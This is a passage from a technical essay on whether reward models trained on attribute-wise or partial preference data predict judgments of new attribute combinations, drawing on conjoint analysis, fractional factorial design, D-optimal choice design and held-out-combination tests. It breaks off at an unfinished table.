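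Training may not find the right form even when it is available. Lippl and Stachenfeld describe two ways this happens. The first, which they call a *memorization leak*, arises even when the truth is perfectly additive. In these models, gradient descent, the usual training procedure, settles on the fit with the smallest sum of squared weights, which divides each prediction among all the available features. Part of each training value is therefore assigned to the term for that exact pair, and that part is missing from the prediction for a new pair.

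They calculate the loss for a task in which the model has to add two numbers, each represented by an arbitrary symbol. If the numbers run from −4 to 4 and the model trains on every pair that contains one of p chosen numbers (whose average is zero), its answers for new pairs are the true sums multiplied by

m = pS / (1 + (p − 2)S).

S is the share of the internal representation devoted to each single component. When S is at its maximum of 1/2, none of the representation is devoted to the pair. If S = 0.4 and the model trains only on the 17 pairs that contain a zero, m is 2/3. If it trains instead on all pairs that contain at least one of three chosen numbers, the training set grows to 45 of the 81 pairs and m rises to 6/7.

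New pairs keep their order among themselves because their scores all shrink by the same factor, but their order relative to familiar pairs can change. With m = 2/3, the new pair 2 and 3 scores 3.3 instead of 5, so it ranks below the familiar pair 4 and 0, which the model correctly scores as 4. A reward model with the same fault would underrate good new combinations and overrate bad ones relative to the responses it trained on.

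The other failure is *shortcut bias*, in which the model relies on a pattern that happens to hold in the training data. In the researchers' task, a context determines which of two features gives the answer. To translate it into judgments of writing, suppose that only accuracy matters for factual prompts and only originality for creative ones, and that the training data contain no responses that are original but inaccurate. That leaves three kinds of response:

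| Response | Factual prompt | Creative prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate, original | good | good |
| Accurate, unoriginal | good | bad |
| Inaccurate, unoriginal | bad | bad |
| Inaccurate, original (untested) | bad | good |

The rule "factual is good, creative is bad" is right for four of the six tested cells, and a model can memorize the other two. The rule is wrong for both cells in the untested row. In the kernel calculations, each model got either all or none of the new cases right, depending on how strongly it represented pairs of components compared with single components. Far more models succeeded when the researchers left out fewer combinations, which reduced the share of the training data that context alone predicted from 2/3 to 9/16.

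Lippl and Stachenfeld then trained image networks with three common architectures on both tasks. Each input combined pictures of handwritten digits or everyday objects, and each kind of picture stood for a number or a feature. The networks behaved much as the theory predicts. A conjunction-wise additive formula described their answers to new combinations well. In the addition task, those answers were compressed towards zero, though usually less so with larger training sets. In the context task, the networks did worse than chance when the largest set of combinations was missing and better than chance when fewer were missing.

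The sizes of the effects did not match the formula. The networks' internal representations changed substantially during training, whereas the theory assumes they stay fixed. The researchers also say that very large models, such as language models, still need testing. A pretrained language model's training text includes descriptions of people who are confidently wrong, and the model may already represent being confidently wrong as a single feature. If so, it would violate the assumption about similarity and could get the new combination right for reasons unrelated to the preference data.

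### Observed interactions can extend to larger combinations

If a developer knows which interactions exist, a version of the hull argument covers them too. Yi, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Modulation Models*, consider attributes that are either present or absent. Suppose that two models agree on a collection of attribute sets, that the collection includes every subset of each of its members, and that neither model has interactions outside it. Then they agree on all possible sets. The theorem is about models that generate data under given conditions, but the algebra applies equally to scores. With no interaction larger than a pair, the value of a profile with attributes A, B and C is

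u(ABC) = u(AB) + u(AC) + u(BC) − u(A) − u(B) − u(C) + u(none).

With 13 attributes, the values of 92 profiles (the empty profile, the 13 single attributes and the 78 pairs) determine the values of all 8,192.

The formula is reliable only if no larger interactions exist, and the 92 profiles cannot show whether any do. In the example from Gilbert and colleagues, the only interaction needs three attributes at once. The formula predicts 6 for those three together, but the true value is −4.

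We can sometimes infer an interaction from data in which only one attribute varies at a time. *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions* (Šola, Shen and Bühlmann, 2026) does this for problems such as predicting the effect of two drugs together from tests of each drug alone. The simplest version of its model adds the attributes and random noise, then passes the total through a curve. Because the noise also passes through the curve, we can infer its shape from the spread of the responses. For instance, if ratings near 1 scatter by about 0.1 and ratings near 3 by about 0.3, the attributes probably multiply, and the clear right answer from the earlier table should be worth 6 instead of 4.

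In this simplest version, a change of scale would remove the interaction. The full model adds a separate curve for each attribute and can represent interactions that a change of scale would not remove. It still requires noise that enters before the interaction curve and moves the response in only one direction. Šola and colleagues note that their conclusions fail for the more usual models, where the noise enters after the interaction curve. A choice between two answers also contains less information than a measured response, because it doesn't show the spread directly.

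### Recognizing familiar attributes in new combinations

So far, the scorer has been given each profile's attributes. A scorer that has to read them from text or images can fail even on a profile well inside the hull. Mahajan and colleagues tested their classifier on pictures of land birds and water birds against land or water backgrounds, removing one of the four combinations from the training data each time. In theory, the other three always determine the missing one. An ordinary classifier was right on 43% of the pictures in its worst group, compared with 62% when it had trained on all four combinations. Their method reached 79%, compared with 86% when trained on all four, so it recovered most but not all of the loss.

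Li and Xiao (2026), in *Reachability Is Not Generalization*, studied a similar problem in videos of people assembling things. An action such as tightening a screw consists of a verb and a noun. A classifier that treats each action as one category can never name a pair it hasn't seen, so its accuracy on new pairs is zero by construction. The usual remedy is to predict the verb and the noun separately and add the logarithms of their probabilities. Li and Xiao held out some pairs from three datasets, while making sure that every verb and noun still occurred in training with other partners. They compared two separate networks with a single shared network that has two outputs. The figures are the percentages of actions that each system named correctly:

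| Dataset | Separate, seen pairs | Separate, new pairs | Shared, seen pairs | Shared, new pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MECCANO | 44.3 | 12.8 | 48.4 | 1.7 |
| HAViD | 52.8 | 21.1 | 51.1 | 7.9 |
| IMPACT | 49.0 | 23.3 | 51.0 | 6.1 |

Predicting verbs and nouns separately can produce new pairs, but accuracy falls from 49.0% to 23.3% on IMPACT and by more than half on the other two datasets. The combination rule is unlikely to be the cause, because an action is correct exactly when its verb and noun are both correct, so every mistake involves at least one wrong component.

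Accuracy on new verb-noun pairs was higher when the verb and noun were common in the training data. The rank correlation between accuracy and how common they were was 0.49 on MECCANO, 0.56 on IMPACT and 0.69 on HAViD, although the MECCANO figure is based on only six held-out pairs. Errors were also more frequent for the component with the larger vocabulary, which was the noun in two datasets and the verb in IMPACT, which has 22 verbs and 18 nouns.

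The shared network's accuracy for each component was within two percentage points of the separate networks' on seen pairs, but it fell by 6 to 15 points more on new pairs. Li and Xiao conclude that joint training teaches the network to use the noun as a clue to the verb and vice versa, which helps only when the usual pairs appear. Size does not explain the difference, because the separate networks kept most of their advantage when the researchers froze half of each one to match the shared network's number of trainable parameters.

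These percentages don't carry over to reward models, because verbs and nouns have correct labels, whereas ratings of tone and helpfulness depend on the judge. But a reward model that uses one network to score both correctness and tone could likewise learn to predict one from the other, and its accuracy on familiar combinations would not reveal this.

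## How the choice of examples hides or reveals interactions

For an additive judge, the smallest set of profiles that determines the values of all the others has as many profiles as the additive model has unknowns. The model can fit any values that judges give to such a set, even if the attributes interact, so a developer gets a full set of predictions and no sign of which ones are wrong. Testing additivity requires extra profiles whose values the model could predict incorrectly.

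### Testing half of the profiles

A *full factorial* design can reveal any interaction because it contains every combination of levels. But each new attribute multiplies the number of combinations, so analysts often use a *fractional factorial*, a subset chosen by a rule. *Fractional Factorial Designs*, a guide from the statistical software maker JMP, explains that this rule determines which effects the analyst can't tell apart.

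Suppose answers can be right or wrong, with or without an example, and with or without an explanation. A judge values a wrong answer with neither at 3, adds 2 if the answer is right, and adds another 2 if it has both an example and an explanation. Either one alone adds nothing. One possible half fraction consists of the four profiles marked "tested":

| | Wrong | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 3 | 5 (tested) |
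| Example only | 3 (tested) | 5 |
| Explanation only | 3 (tested) | 5 |
| Both | 5 | 7 (tested) |

Being right adds 2 points in every row, but it appears to add 3 because the tested right answers average 6 and the tested wrong ones average 3. The extra point comes from the example and the explanation, since each tested right answer has both or neither and each tested wrong answer has exactly one.

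In factorial designs, an attribute's *main effect* is the average value at one of its levels minus the average at the other, which for correctness is 2. The interaction between explanation and example is also a difference between averages. Over all eight profiles, answers with both or neither average 5 and answers with exactly one average 4, so the interaction is 1. (This convention halves the difference of differences, which is 2 here because an explanation adds 2 to answers with an example and nothing to answers without one.) In the half fraction, the estimate for correctness is the sum of its main effect and this interaction, 2 + 1 = 3.

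If we code the two levels of each attribute as 1 and −1, each attribute's column of codes in this half fraction is the product of the other two columns. *Confounding (also called aliasing)*, in the handbook of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives this as 1 = 23, 2 = 13 and 3 = 12. Every main effect is therefore aliased with the interaction of the other two attributes, and no analysis can separate the two because their columns are identical. The other four profiles have the same problem with the sign reversed, and they would put the value of being right at 2 − 1 = 1. We need both halves to get the correct figure.

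The additive model fits the four tested profiles exactly and is off by one point on each of the others. It scores a right answer whose only extra is an example at 6 and a wrong answer with both extras at 4, so it predicts that the judge will choose the right answer 88% of the time. The judge actually values both answers at 5 and would choose each half the time.

Much larger errors are possible. In an example from Stat-Ease's *What's Behind Aliasing in Fractional-Factorial Designs*, the main effect of one factor is −1 and the interaction of the other two is −21.5. The half fraction gives only their sum, −22.5, which the software may label with the name of the first factor alone. Analysts who use such designs assume that interactions are small compared with main effects, which NIST calls the sparsity of effects.

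### Resolution

The *resolution* of a design, usually written as a Roman numeral, shows how far the aliasing reaches. By the definition in MathWorks' *Fractional Factorial Designs*, a design has resolution R if no effect involving n attributes is aliased with an effect involving fewer than R − n. The half fraction above has resolution III, since it mixes main effects (one attribute) with interactions of pairs (two attributes). The last column gives the size of the smallest standard fractions for 13 attributes with two levels each:

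| Resolution | Effects that the design may fail to separate | Profiles |
|---|---|---|
| III | Main effects from pairs | 16 |
| IV | Pairs from other pairs | 32 |
| V | Pairs from groups of three | 256 |
| Full factorial | None | 8,192 |

A resolution IV design is a useful compromise for someone who mainly wants part-worths. Interactions between pairs of attributes don't distort the main effects, and the design can still show that some pair interacts. In NIST's example, with six attributes and 16 profiles, the interaction of attributes 1 and 5 is aliased with that of 2 and 3. If the combined effect is large, you can't tell which pair is responsible, and two interactions of opposite sign could cancel.

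*Conjoint Analysis in Marketing* (Green and Srinivasan, 1990) reported that most commercial studies used designs that exclude or severely limit interactions. The average commercial study had 16 profiles for eight attributes with three levels each. An additive model of such a study has 17 unknowns (a baseline and two differences per attribute), so 16 profiles are too few to determine all the part-worths or to test whether they add up. The paper also describes compromise designs, which add enough profiles to measure a few interactions the researcher chose in advance.

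### Efficient for which model?

Real attributes rarely fit a standard fraction, since some have two levels and others five, and some combinations make no sense. Analysts then let a computer search for a design with high *D-efficiency*. Sawtooth Software, which makes programs for conjoint analysis, takes the measure from a 1994 article by Kuhfeld, Tobias and Garratt. For ratings of single profiles, it is

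D-efficiency = 100 × |X′X|^(1/p) / N.

X has one row for each of the N profiles and one column for each of the p parameters, with the levels coded so that a perfectly balanced design scores 100. The larger the determinant of X′X, written |X′X|, the smaller the joint uncertainty about the parameters.

For the half fraction, X has four columns, one for the constant and one for each attribute. X′X has 4s on its diagonal and 0s elsewhere, so its determinant is 4⁴ = 256 and the D-efficiency is 100 × 4 / 4 = 100, the highest possible for the additive model. If we add a column for the interaction of example and explanation, it is identical to the column for correctness. The determinant and the D-efficiency are then both 0, and the same four profiles cannot estimate this larger model. An efficiency score therefore shows whether a design can expose a failure of additivity only if the analyst included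 the interaction in the model.

For paired choices, the calculation also depends on how evenly matched the options are. If x(a) and x(b) list the attribute codes of two answers, d = x(a) − x(b), and p is the Bradley-Terry probability that a wins, then one comparison contributes the *information matrix*

p(1 − p) d dᵀ.

The developer adds these matrices over all comparisons, and the inverse of the total approximates the uncertainty of the estimated part-worths. Sawtooth Software's *D-Efficiency In Depth* gives a version for tasks with any number of options, which reduces to this formula for two options.

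The factor p(1 − p) is largest, at 0.25, when each answer wins half the time. If one wins 98% of the time, the factor is about 0.02, so it takes roughly 13 such comparisons to learn as much as from one evenly matched pair with the same attribute differences. This is the argument for *utility balance*, pairing options that judges value about equally. Huber and Zwerina (1996), in *The importance of utility balance in efficient choice designs*, noted that earlier designers had assumed all the part-worths to be zero, and showed that reasonable guesses at them allow better-balanced and more efficient designs.

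If every pair were perfectly balanced, judges would choose at random, so the data would show which trade-offs leave them indifferent but not how strongly they prefer anything. Choosing each question in response to earlier answers can also distort the results. *The Impact of Utility Balance and Endogeneity in Conjoint Analysis* proves, for two attributes without interactions, that choosing questions this way to achieve balance biases the estimated part-worths upward, and small ones proportionally more.

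### Pairs that an additive model treats as the same question

In the example of the confident wrong answer, judges value a hedged wrong answer at 0, a hedged right one at 4, a confident right one at 5 and a confident wrong one at −3. A developer who had only the first three values would predict that confident wording wins 73% of the time in both of these comparisons:

- a confident right answer against a hedged right one
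- a confident wrong answer against a hedged wrong one

Under the additive model, the two comparisons also have the same d, since only the wording differs, so their information matrices are identical. Making each comparison 100 times has the same D-efficiency as making the first one 200 times, but only the plan with both comparisons would reveal that judges dislike confident mistakes.

Pairs that differ on every attribute can be even worse. With correctness and wording, there are only two such pairs. Judges value a confident right answer 5 more than a hedged wrong one, and a hedged right answer 7 more than a confident wrong one. An additive model fits both differences exactly by giving correctness a value of 6 and confidence a value of −1. It then predicts that judges will choose the hedged right answer over the confident right one 73% of the time, but they actually choose the confident one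 73% of the time. The model fails even though all four profiles were in the training data, because no comparison held correctness fixed.

Sawtooth Software's *Attribute Interactions* recommends some *level overlap*, meaning that the two options in a comparison share a level of some attribute. For example, to measure how the value of confidence depends on correctness, a developer needs pairs of right answers and pairs of wrong answers in which the two answers differ in how confidently they are worded.

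### An average effect depends on the mix

The −1 for confidence in the last example is an average of its value on right answers (+1) and wrong answers (−3), with equal weight on each. In general, if a share q of the answers is right, the average value of confidence is

q × 1 + (1 − q) × (−3) = 4q − 3.

The average effect of confident wording is +0.6 when 90% of the answers are right and −1 when half are right. Two developers could therefore survey the same judges, one with answers from a strong language model and the other with answers from a weak one, and reach opposite conclusions about confident wording. Each average would be correct for its own mix of answers but misleading for the other.

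Political scientists have studied this problem in surveys about candidates. De la Cuesta, Egami and Imai, in *Improving the External Validity of Conjoint Analysis* (2022), reviewed conjoint studies published in political science journals from 2014 to 2018 and found that 88% gave every level of every attribute the same chance of appearing. They showed that changing how often the levels appear changes an attribute's average effect only if the attribute interacts with others. In the confidence example, the average effect changes by the interaction times the change in the share of right answers, 4 × (0.5 − 0.9) = −1.6.

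They reanalyzed an experiment by Ono and Burden, in which 1,583 people each chose between ten pairs of invented candidates with 13 attributes. Two-thirds of the Republican profiles had a neutral or pro-choice position on abortion, whereas only 3 of the 296 actual Republican legislators in the data did. De la Cuesta and colleagues fitted a model with all two-way interactions to the original choices and simulated studies with more realistic profiles. The table shows how many percentage points being a woman adds to a congressional candidate's chance of being chosen:

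| Mix of profiles | Effect of being a woman | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All levels equally likely | −0.09 | −1.71 to 1.48 |
| Like Democratic legislators | +5.69 | 4.13 to 7.25 |
| Like Republican legislators | −1.98 | −3.54 to −0.42 |

The intervals for the realistic mixes are probably too narrow, because the simulation doesn't account for error in the fitted model. Reweighting the original data directly gave a similar estimate for the Democratic mix, +6.17, but with much larger standard errors. Party accounted for less than 20% of the gap between the uniform and Democratic figures. The rest was spread over many attributes, including 1.6 points from national security policy, so testing only the interaction of gender and party would have missed most of the gap. For presidential candidates, the mix made little difference, because gender hardly interacted with other attributes.

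Their second case is closer to attribute-wise learning. In an experiment by Peterson, respondents always saw each candidate's party but only a random selection from nine other attributes. When each of the other attributes appeared 20% of the time, sharing the respondent's party raised a candidate's chance of being chosen by about 62 points. When each appeared 80% of the time, this fell to about 38 points. Most of the drop came from showing positions on abortion and government spending, which suggests that respondents had been using party to guess those positions. Similarly, a judge who sees only that an answer is confident may guess that it is also right. De la Cuesta and colleagues remark that if attributes didn't affect one another's evaluation, researchers could ask about each one separately and would not need conjoint experiments.

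An average effect near zero is especially easy to misread as no effect. If exactly 75% of the answers are right, confidence has an average effect of 0, although judges care about it in every answer. Ham, Imai and Janson (2022), in *Using Machine Learning to Test Causal Hypotheses in Conjoint Analysis*, offer a test of whether an attribute matters in any way. The analyst repeatedly redraws that attribute at random, leaves everything else unchanged, and checks whether a machine-learning model finds a stronger pattern in the real data than in the redrawn versions. The test assumes only that the researchers assigned the attribute at random. Applied to the Ono and Burden data, it showed that gender did matter for congressional candidates. It doesn't show the direction or size of an attribute's effect.

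### What it costs to check

Thirteen attributes form 13 × 12 / 2 = 78 pairs, and each pair may interact. You can estimate all 78 interactions from one dataset if the design doesn't alias them, but each estimate is less precise than that of a main effect. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (Andrew Gelman, 2023) explains the rule of thumb in its title.

Suppose N answers each get one rating. Half are confident and half hedged, half of each kind are right, and the ratings have a standard deviation of σ around the average for their kind. The estimated main effect of confidence is the difference between two averages of N/2 ratings, so its standard error is

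√(σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2)) = 2σ/√N.

The interaction is the effect of confidence among right answers minus its effect among wrong ones. It involves four averages of N/4 ratings each, and its standard error is

√(4 × σ²/(N/4)) = 4σ/√N.

The interaction therefore has twice the standard error of the main effect. If it is also half as large, its ratio of effect to standard error is a quarter of the main effect's. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of ratings, so the developer needs 4² = 16 times as many ratings to detect the interaction as reliably as the main effect.

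The 16 depends on the assumed size. In general, the factor is 4 × (main effect / interaction)². The first three rows of this table are Gelman's examples, and the last is the confidence example:

| Effect in each half | Main effect | Interaction | Data needed, relative to the main effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 and 25 | 20 | 10 | 16 times |
| 10 and 30 | 20 | 20 | 4 times |
| 0 and 40 | 20 | 40 | the same |
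| +1 and −3 | −1 | 4 | a quarter |

About 30 comparisons would usually be enough to detect a crossover as strong as the one in the last row (an interaction of 4 in Bradley-Terry terms), if half are between right answers and half between wrong ones. It takes about 125 comparisons to detect a reward difference of 0.5 with 80% probability, and about 2,000 to detect an interaction of 0.25.

Studies that are too small also overestimate the interactions they detect. Gelman calculates that a study with an 80% chance of detecting a main effect has only a 10% chance of detecting an interaction half as large. When it does detect one, the estimate is on average more than three times the interaction's true size.

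Checking all 78 pairs at the usual 5% level would produce about four false alarms even if no attributes interacted. Dividing the 5% by 78, known as the Bonferroni correction, keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%, but it raises the factor of 16 to about 37. A developer can instead run one overall test that compares a model with all the interactions to one with none. Wang, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Subgroup and Context Effects in Conjoint Experiments*, review this test for interactions between attributes and the kind of respondent or situation. They cite Liu and Shiraito's warning that false alarms become more likely when researchers fit a model with many terms to a small survey.

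Even real interactions can make predictions worse if the data are too few to estimate them well. Green and Srinivasan give a formula for the expected squared error of a model's predictions, as a fraction of the variance of the ratings:

(R²_g − R²_m) + (1 − R²_g)(1 + k/n).

Here R²_m is the share of the variance that the model explains, R²_g is the share that the most general model considered explains (both adjusted for the number of parameters), k is the number of parameters in the model and n is the number of rated profiles. The first term reflects the error from leaving something out, and k/n reflects the error from estimating more parameters. Suppose an additive model with 14 parameters explains 80% of the variance, and a model with all 78 interactions, which has 92 parameters, explains 85%. With 200 profiles, the additive model has the lower expected error (0.211 against 0.219). With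 1,000 profiles, the larger model's expected error is clearly lower (0.164 against 0.202). But the formula averages over all the profiles, so a severe crossover in a rare combination hardly affects it. A developer who worries about confident mistakes should test that interaction directly, whichever model has the lower average error.

### Optimal design for reward-model data

Researchers have recently applied these ideas to the comparisons that train reward models, partly because of a theorem of Kiefer and Wolfowitz, which *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses. For N ratings with noise variance σ², the theorem implies that under a D-optimal design, the variance of each profile's predicted value is at most pσ²/N, where p is again the number of parameters. With 13 two-level attributes, p is 14 for the additive model and 92 with all pairs, so the same worst-case precision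 requires about 6.6 times as many ratings if pairs may interact. The bound covers all 8,192 profiles, including untested ones, but it limits only the error from noise and assumes that the model has the right form.

*Reviving The Classics* (2025) applies D-optimal design to the last layer of a reward model, where the reward is a weighted sum of features the network computes. The method estimates each win probability p with the current best model, then favors comparisons that are closely matched and different from earlier ones. Both criteria come from the information matrix, in which p(1 − p) measures how closely matched a comparison is and d dᵀ measures the direction of the feature difference d.

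*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) tested several selection methods on Anthropic HH, a public collection of human choices between AI responses. The researchers requested labels in batches of 50 and averaged results over 50 runs, each with a new random split into training and test data. D-optimal design did well early on but then improved little, because this version didn't use the labels already collected. The researchers' own method combined its criterion with uncertainty sampling, which picks comparisons whose outcome the current model can't predict confidently, and it consistently beat the other methods.

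The best comparisons also depend on what the developer wants them for. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) observes that most work on choosing comparisons aims to learn preferences or rewards accurately, whereas it studies the language model that results from training. It also cites a 2008 result by Graßhoff and Schwabe, who found that the best design for a Bradley-Terry model can depend strongly on the utilities that the data are collected to estimate.

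Whether these methods allow for interactions depends on their features. *Efficient Personalization of Generative Models via Optimal Experimental Design* (2025) models the reward as a weighted sum of known features. If the features are "right" and "confident", the method doesn't favor comparisons for exposing their interaction. Adding "right and confident" as a feature makes it select such comparisons. Last-layer network features may already encode some combinations, but the developer doesn't know which ones. Tests with random splits can't show which ones either, because the same combinations usually appear in both the training and the test data.

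A developer who suspects particular interactions can add them to the model before searching for a design. If the suspicion is vaguer, a 1994 method by DuMouchel and Jones, cited in the SAS documentation for its design software, makes D-optimal designs depend less on the assumed model. The method treats some terms as possible but probably small, so the design keeps some profiles that would reveal them.

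### A held-out-combination test

A developer can test directly whether a reward model predicts judgments of new combinations by removing a combination from training and then comparing the model's predictions for it with people's choices. The procedure has eight steps.

1. **Choose the combination.** Pick one where a crossover is plausible and a mistake would be costly, such as wrong and confident. The remaining profiles must still settle its value under the additive rule (that is, it must lie in their affine hull).

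2. **Remove it everywhere.** Take it out of the training data for every attribute scorer and out of the comparisons that set the weights. People should label the attributes for this step, because a scorer that mistakes confident errors for right answers would leave them in. Train a control model too, on data from which an equal number of randomly chosen responses is missing.

3. **Write test pairs that overlap.** For each of many questions, write one wrong answer in confident and hedged wording and one right answer in confident and hedged wording. Compare the wordings within each pair, then add comparisons that trade one attribute against the other, such as confident and wrong against hedged and right.

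4. **Screen the judges without using the held-out combination.** *What Catches the Eye?* (2026), a conjoint study of infographics, recommends that future studies exclude respondents who choose correctly in fewer than 80% of dominated pairs, where one option is better on every attribute. In such a check, both options should be familiar. If the developer assumed that confidence is always an advantage, the screening would throw out exactly those judges who penalize confident mistakes.

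5. **Set the number of comparisons in advance.** Suppose the model predicts that confident wording will win 73% of the time. About 32 independent comparisons give an 80% chance of noticing that judges are really indifferent, but it takes about 640 to notice that the true figure is 68%. Choices by one judge, or about one question, tend to resemble each other, so the comparisons should cover many of both.

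6. **Compare choice rates as well as accuracy.** Subtracting the log-odds of choosing confident wording for wrong answers from those for right answers gives the interaction. Use the model's accuracy on familiar pairs as the benchmark, since nobody can predict noisy choices perfectly.

7. **Look for the cause of any failure.** Check the scorers, the weights and the combination rule in that order, as in the first section. Fit any changes on half of the new comparisons and evaluate them on the other half. If the control model fails as badly as the first one although it trained on confident mistakes, more examples of the same kind are unlikely to help, and the scorers or the combination rule need to change.

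8. **Repeat with other combinations.** Include some groups of three attributes, because two attributes may interact only when a third is present. Report the error for each combination separately, since an average over dozens of harmless ones can hide a crossover.

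## Experiments with people choosing among products and policies

Marketing researchers have tested conjoint models on held-out profiles for decades. They usually estimate part-worths from some of a person's judgments, then predict how the same person will judge other products. Several of these experiments included the self-explicated method, which is the closest human counterpart to learning preferences one attribute at a time.

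### Adding up ratings of the parts

In *Cross-Validation Assessment of Alternatives to Individual-Level Conjoint Analysis*, Green and Helsen (1989) showed 99 business students descriptions of apartments near a university. The apartments differed in walking time to classes, noise, safety, condition, size of the living area and rent. Each attribute had three levels, so there were 729 possible apartments.

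The students began with the parts. They rated the acceptability of every level from 0 to 10, then divided 100 points among the six attributes according to importance. Green and Helsen rescaled each student's acceptability ratings to run from 0 to 1 and the importances to add up to 1. The self-explicated value of apartment x is then

w₁u₁(x₁) + … + w₆u₆(x₆),

where w₁ is the importance of the first attribute and u₁(x₁) is the acceptability of the apartment's level on it. For a student who gave rent 30 of the 100 points and found $360 a month 0.6 acceptable, that rent adds 0.18 to the value of an apartment.

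Next, each student rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to rent each of 18 complete apartments. Green and Helsen estimated part-worths from these ratings by regression. The students then rated 16 more apartments as a test. The test apartments had only the two extreme levels of each attribute. At most two of the first 18 did too, so nearly all the test apartments were new combinations. In the first 18 apartments, rent was unrelated to quality for 45 students and tended to rise with quality for the other 54.

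| | Regression on whole apartments | Self-explicated |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with test ratings, rent unrelated to quality | 0.750 | 0.745 |
| Correlation with test ratings, rent follows quality | 0.723 | 0.732 |
| Favorite predicted, rent unrelated to quality | 62.3% | 62.2% |
| Favorite predicted, rent follows quality | 54.7% | 63.9% |

The favorite was one of eight apartments, so random guessing would pick it 12.5% of the time. None of the differences was statistically significant, but with about 50 students in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference of several points. Green and Helsen also tried six variants that pooled the answers of similar students, and these did no better.

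In a later experiment, the self-explicated method predicted clearly less well than regression on ratings of whole products. Krieger, Green and Umesh (1998), in *Effect of Level of Disaggregation on Conjoint Cross Validations*, asked 128 business students to rate 32 sporty cars from 0 to 100. The cars differed in model, mileage, price, color, sound system and warranty. In a separate task, the students saw eight groups of four cars and divided 100 points among the cars in each group according to how likely they would be to choose each one. The self-explicated predictions correlated 0.60 with these answers, compared with about 0.7 for regression on all 32 ratings. A hybrid method that combined the self-explicated answers with only 16 of the ratings also reached about 0.7, so the students' ratings of separate parts made up for the 16 omitted ratings of whole cars.

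However, from the researchers' description, each student seems to have seen the same 32 cars in both tasks. If so, the experiment measured how well part-worths carry over to a different kind of question, rather than how well they predict judgments of new cars, which is harder.

In 1997 Srinivasan and Park tried another hybrid. They used self-explicated answers to find each person's most important attributes, collected judgments of whole profiles for those attributes only, and combined these judgments with the self-explicated answers. To their surprise, the self-explicated answers alone predicted slightly better than the combination, but the difference was not significant.

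A tie, a loss and an insignificant win are a better record than I would expect from Bouyssou and Pirlot's objection to importance ratings.

One reason may be that the students in both experiments rated every level before dividing their points, so they knew the range of each attribute. Rough weights can also be enough to estimate preferences fairly well. Krieger and colleagues cite an earlier simulation in which the analyst knew only the order of each attribute's levels and which attributes mattered more. When people ranked the levels similarly, the estimated part-worths still had an average correlation of 0.73 with the true ones.

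The amount of data probably explains part of the difference between the two student experiments. Regression estimated 13 unknowns from 18 ratings for the apartments, and 15 unknowns from 32 ratings for the cars. With so few ratings, regression fits some of the noise in them. The self-explicated sum avoids this because it doesn't use those ratings.

When Krieger and colleagues fitted a single set of part-worths to all the students, predictions were much worse than with either method, and the correlation fell to 0.40. They attribute this to attributes such as color, on which tastes differ. If half the judges prefer red and half prefer blue, the pooled part-worths for color will be close to zero even though every judge cares about it. A reward model trained on everyone's comparisons pools its judges in the same way, and their tastes may differ on tone more as they do on color than as they do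 on price.

### A high correlation can hide a crossover

All these methods are additive, so comparing them can reveal which weights are better but not whether adding is right. Nor does a good correlation settle the matter. In the example of the confident wrong answer, suppose an additive model has seen all four profiles and fits them as closely as it can:

| Answer | Judges' value | Best additive fit |
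|---|---|---|
| Hedged, wrong | 0 | −1 |
| Hedged, right | 4 | 5 |
| Confident, right | 5 | 4 |
| Confident, wrong | −3 | −2 |

The two columns have a correlation of 0.95, but the model reverses the judges' preference between wordings of correct answers. Correctness accounts for 88% of the variance in the judges' values, the interaction between correctness and wording for 10%, and wording for 2%. A model that predicts the effect of correctness accurately will therefore have a high correlation even if it gets the effect of wording wrong.

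A more direct check is to fit models with and without interactions and compare their predictions. Elrod, Louviere and Davey did this in 1992, using students' ratings of and choices among rental apartments that varied in rent, number of bedrooms, distance from the university and safety. According to Krieger and colleagues, the researchers fitted three models to the ratings (two linear and one with interactions) and four to the choices (including one that allowed interactions). They then predicted what share of students would choose each apartment in new sets. The ratings models and the choice models predicted similar shares, and neither group was consistently better.

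This was an easy test for additive models, because nearly everyone wants lower rent, a shorter trip and a safer street. A model with roughly correct weights will predict well in such cases even if it misses some interactions. Oliphant and colleagues got a similar result with road-service insurance in the same year and recommended that future comparisons use attributes on which people disagree.

### When leaving out a real interaction helps

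Green and Srinivasan's formula in the previous section showed that, when data are scarce, an additive model can predict better than one that includes real interactions. Hagerty (1986), in *The Cost of Simplifying Preference Models*, derived formulas for the accuracy of conjoint predictions and found that simpler models often have this advantage.

The simplest case has two attributes with levels coded as 1 and −1, and an interaction term b that multiplies the two codes. Leaving out the term makes every prediction wrong by b, for a squared error of b². Including it replaces this error with the error in estimating b. With n ratings in a balanced design and noise variance σ², that squared error averages σ²/n. The term therefore improves predictions only if

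b² > σ²/n.

Suppose a student's ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points around their true values, and the student rates 16 profiles. Then σ²/n = 400/16 = 25. If one attribute adds 12 points more to the true rating at one level of the other attribute than at the other, b is 12/4 = 3. Leaving out this interaction adds b² = 9 to the expected squared prediction error, while estimating it adds 25, so the additive model predicts better even though it omits a real interaction. Estimating the interaction would improve predictions only if it exceeded 20 points.

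Hagerty and Srinivasan (1991), in *Comparing the Predictive Powers of Alternative Multiple Regression Models*, give the condition for any number of extra terms. If the true model has t parameters and the simpler one has m, the true model predicts better when

P²_t − P²_m > (1 − P²_t)(t − m)/n.

P² is the share of the variance that a model would explain if its parameters were known exactly. The right side is the noise variance times the number of extra terms, divided by the number of ratings. Green and Srinivasan's formula leads to the same condition.

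Including interactions between all 15 pairs of Green and Helsen's six attributes would add 15 × 4 = 60 terms. If these terms explained 5% of the variance and noise accounted for 40%, the larger model would predict better only if a student rated more than 0.4 × 60 / 0.05 = 480 apartments, which no student will do.

In practice the analyst must estimate the P² values too. Hagerty and Srinivasan's recommendation amounts to an F-test with a critical value of 2 − m/n. The F statistic averages about 1 when the extra terms are useless and about 2 when they improve predictions just enough to offset the error added by estimating them. For a single term, F = 2 means an estimate 1.4 times its standard error, while the usual significance test requires about 2 times. An interaction can therefore fail the usual test and still improve predictions.

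Cattin and Punj (1984), in *Factors Influencing the Selection of Preference Model Form for Continuous Utility Functions*, simulated the same trade-off for the shape of single attributes. One model gave each of six attributes a straight line, and the other gave every level its own part-worth. The table shows how well each model's predictions correlated with the noise-free values of all 729 combinations:

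| Ratings | Noise in the data | Straight lines | Separate part-worths |
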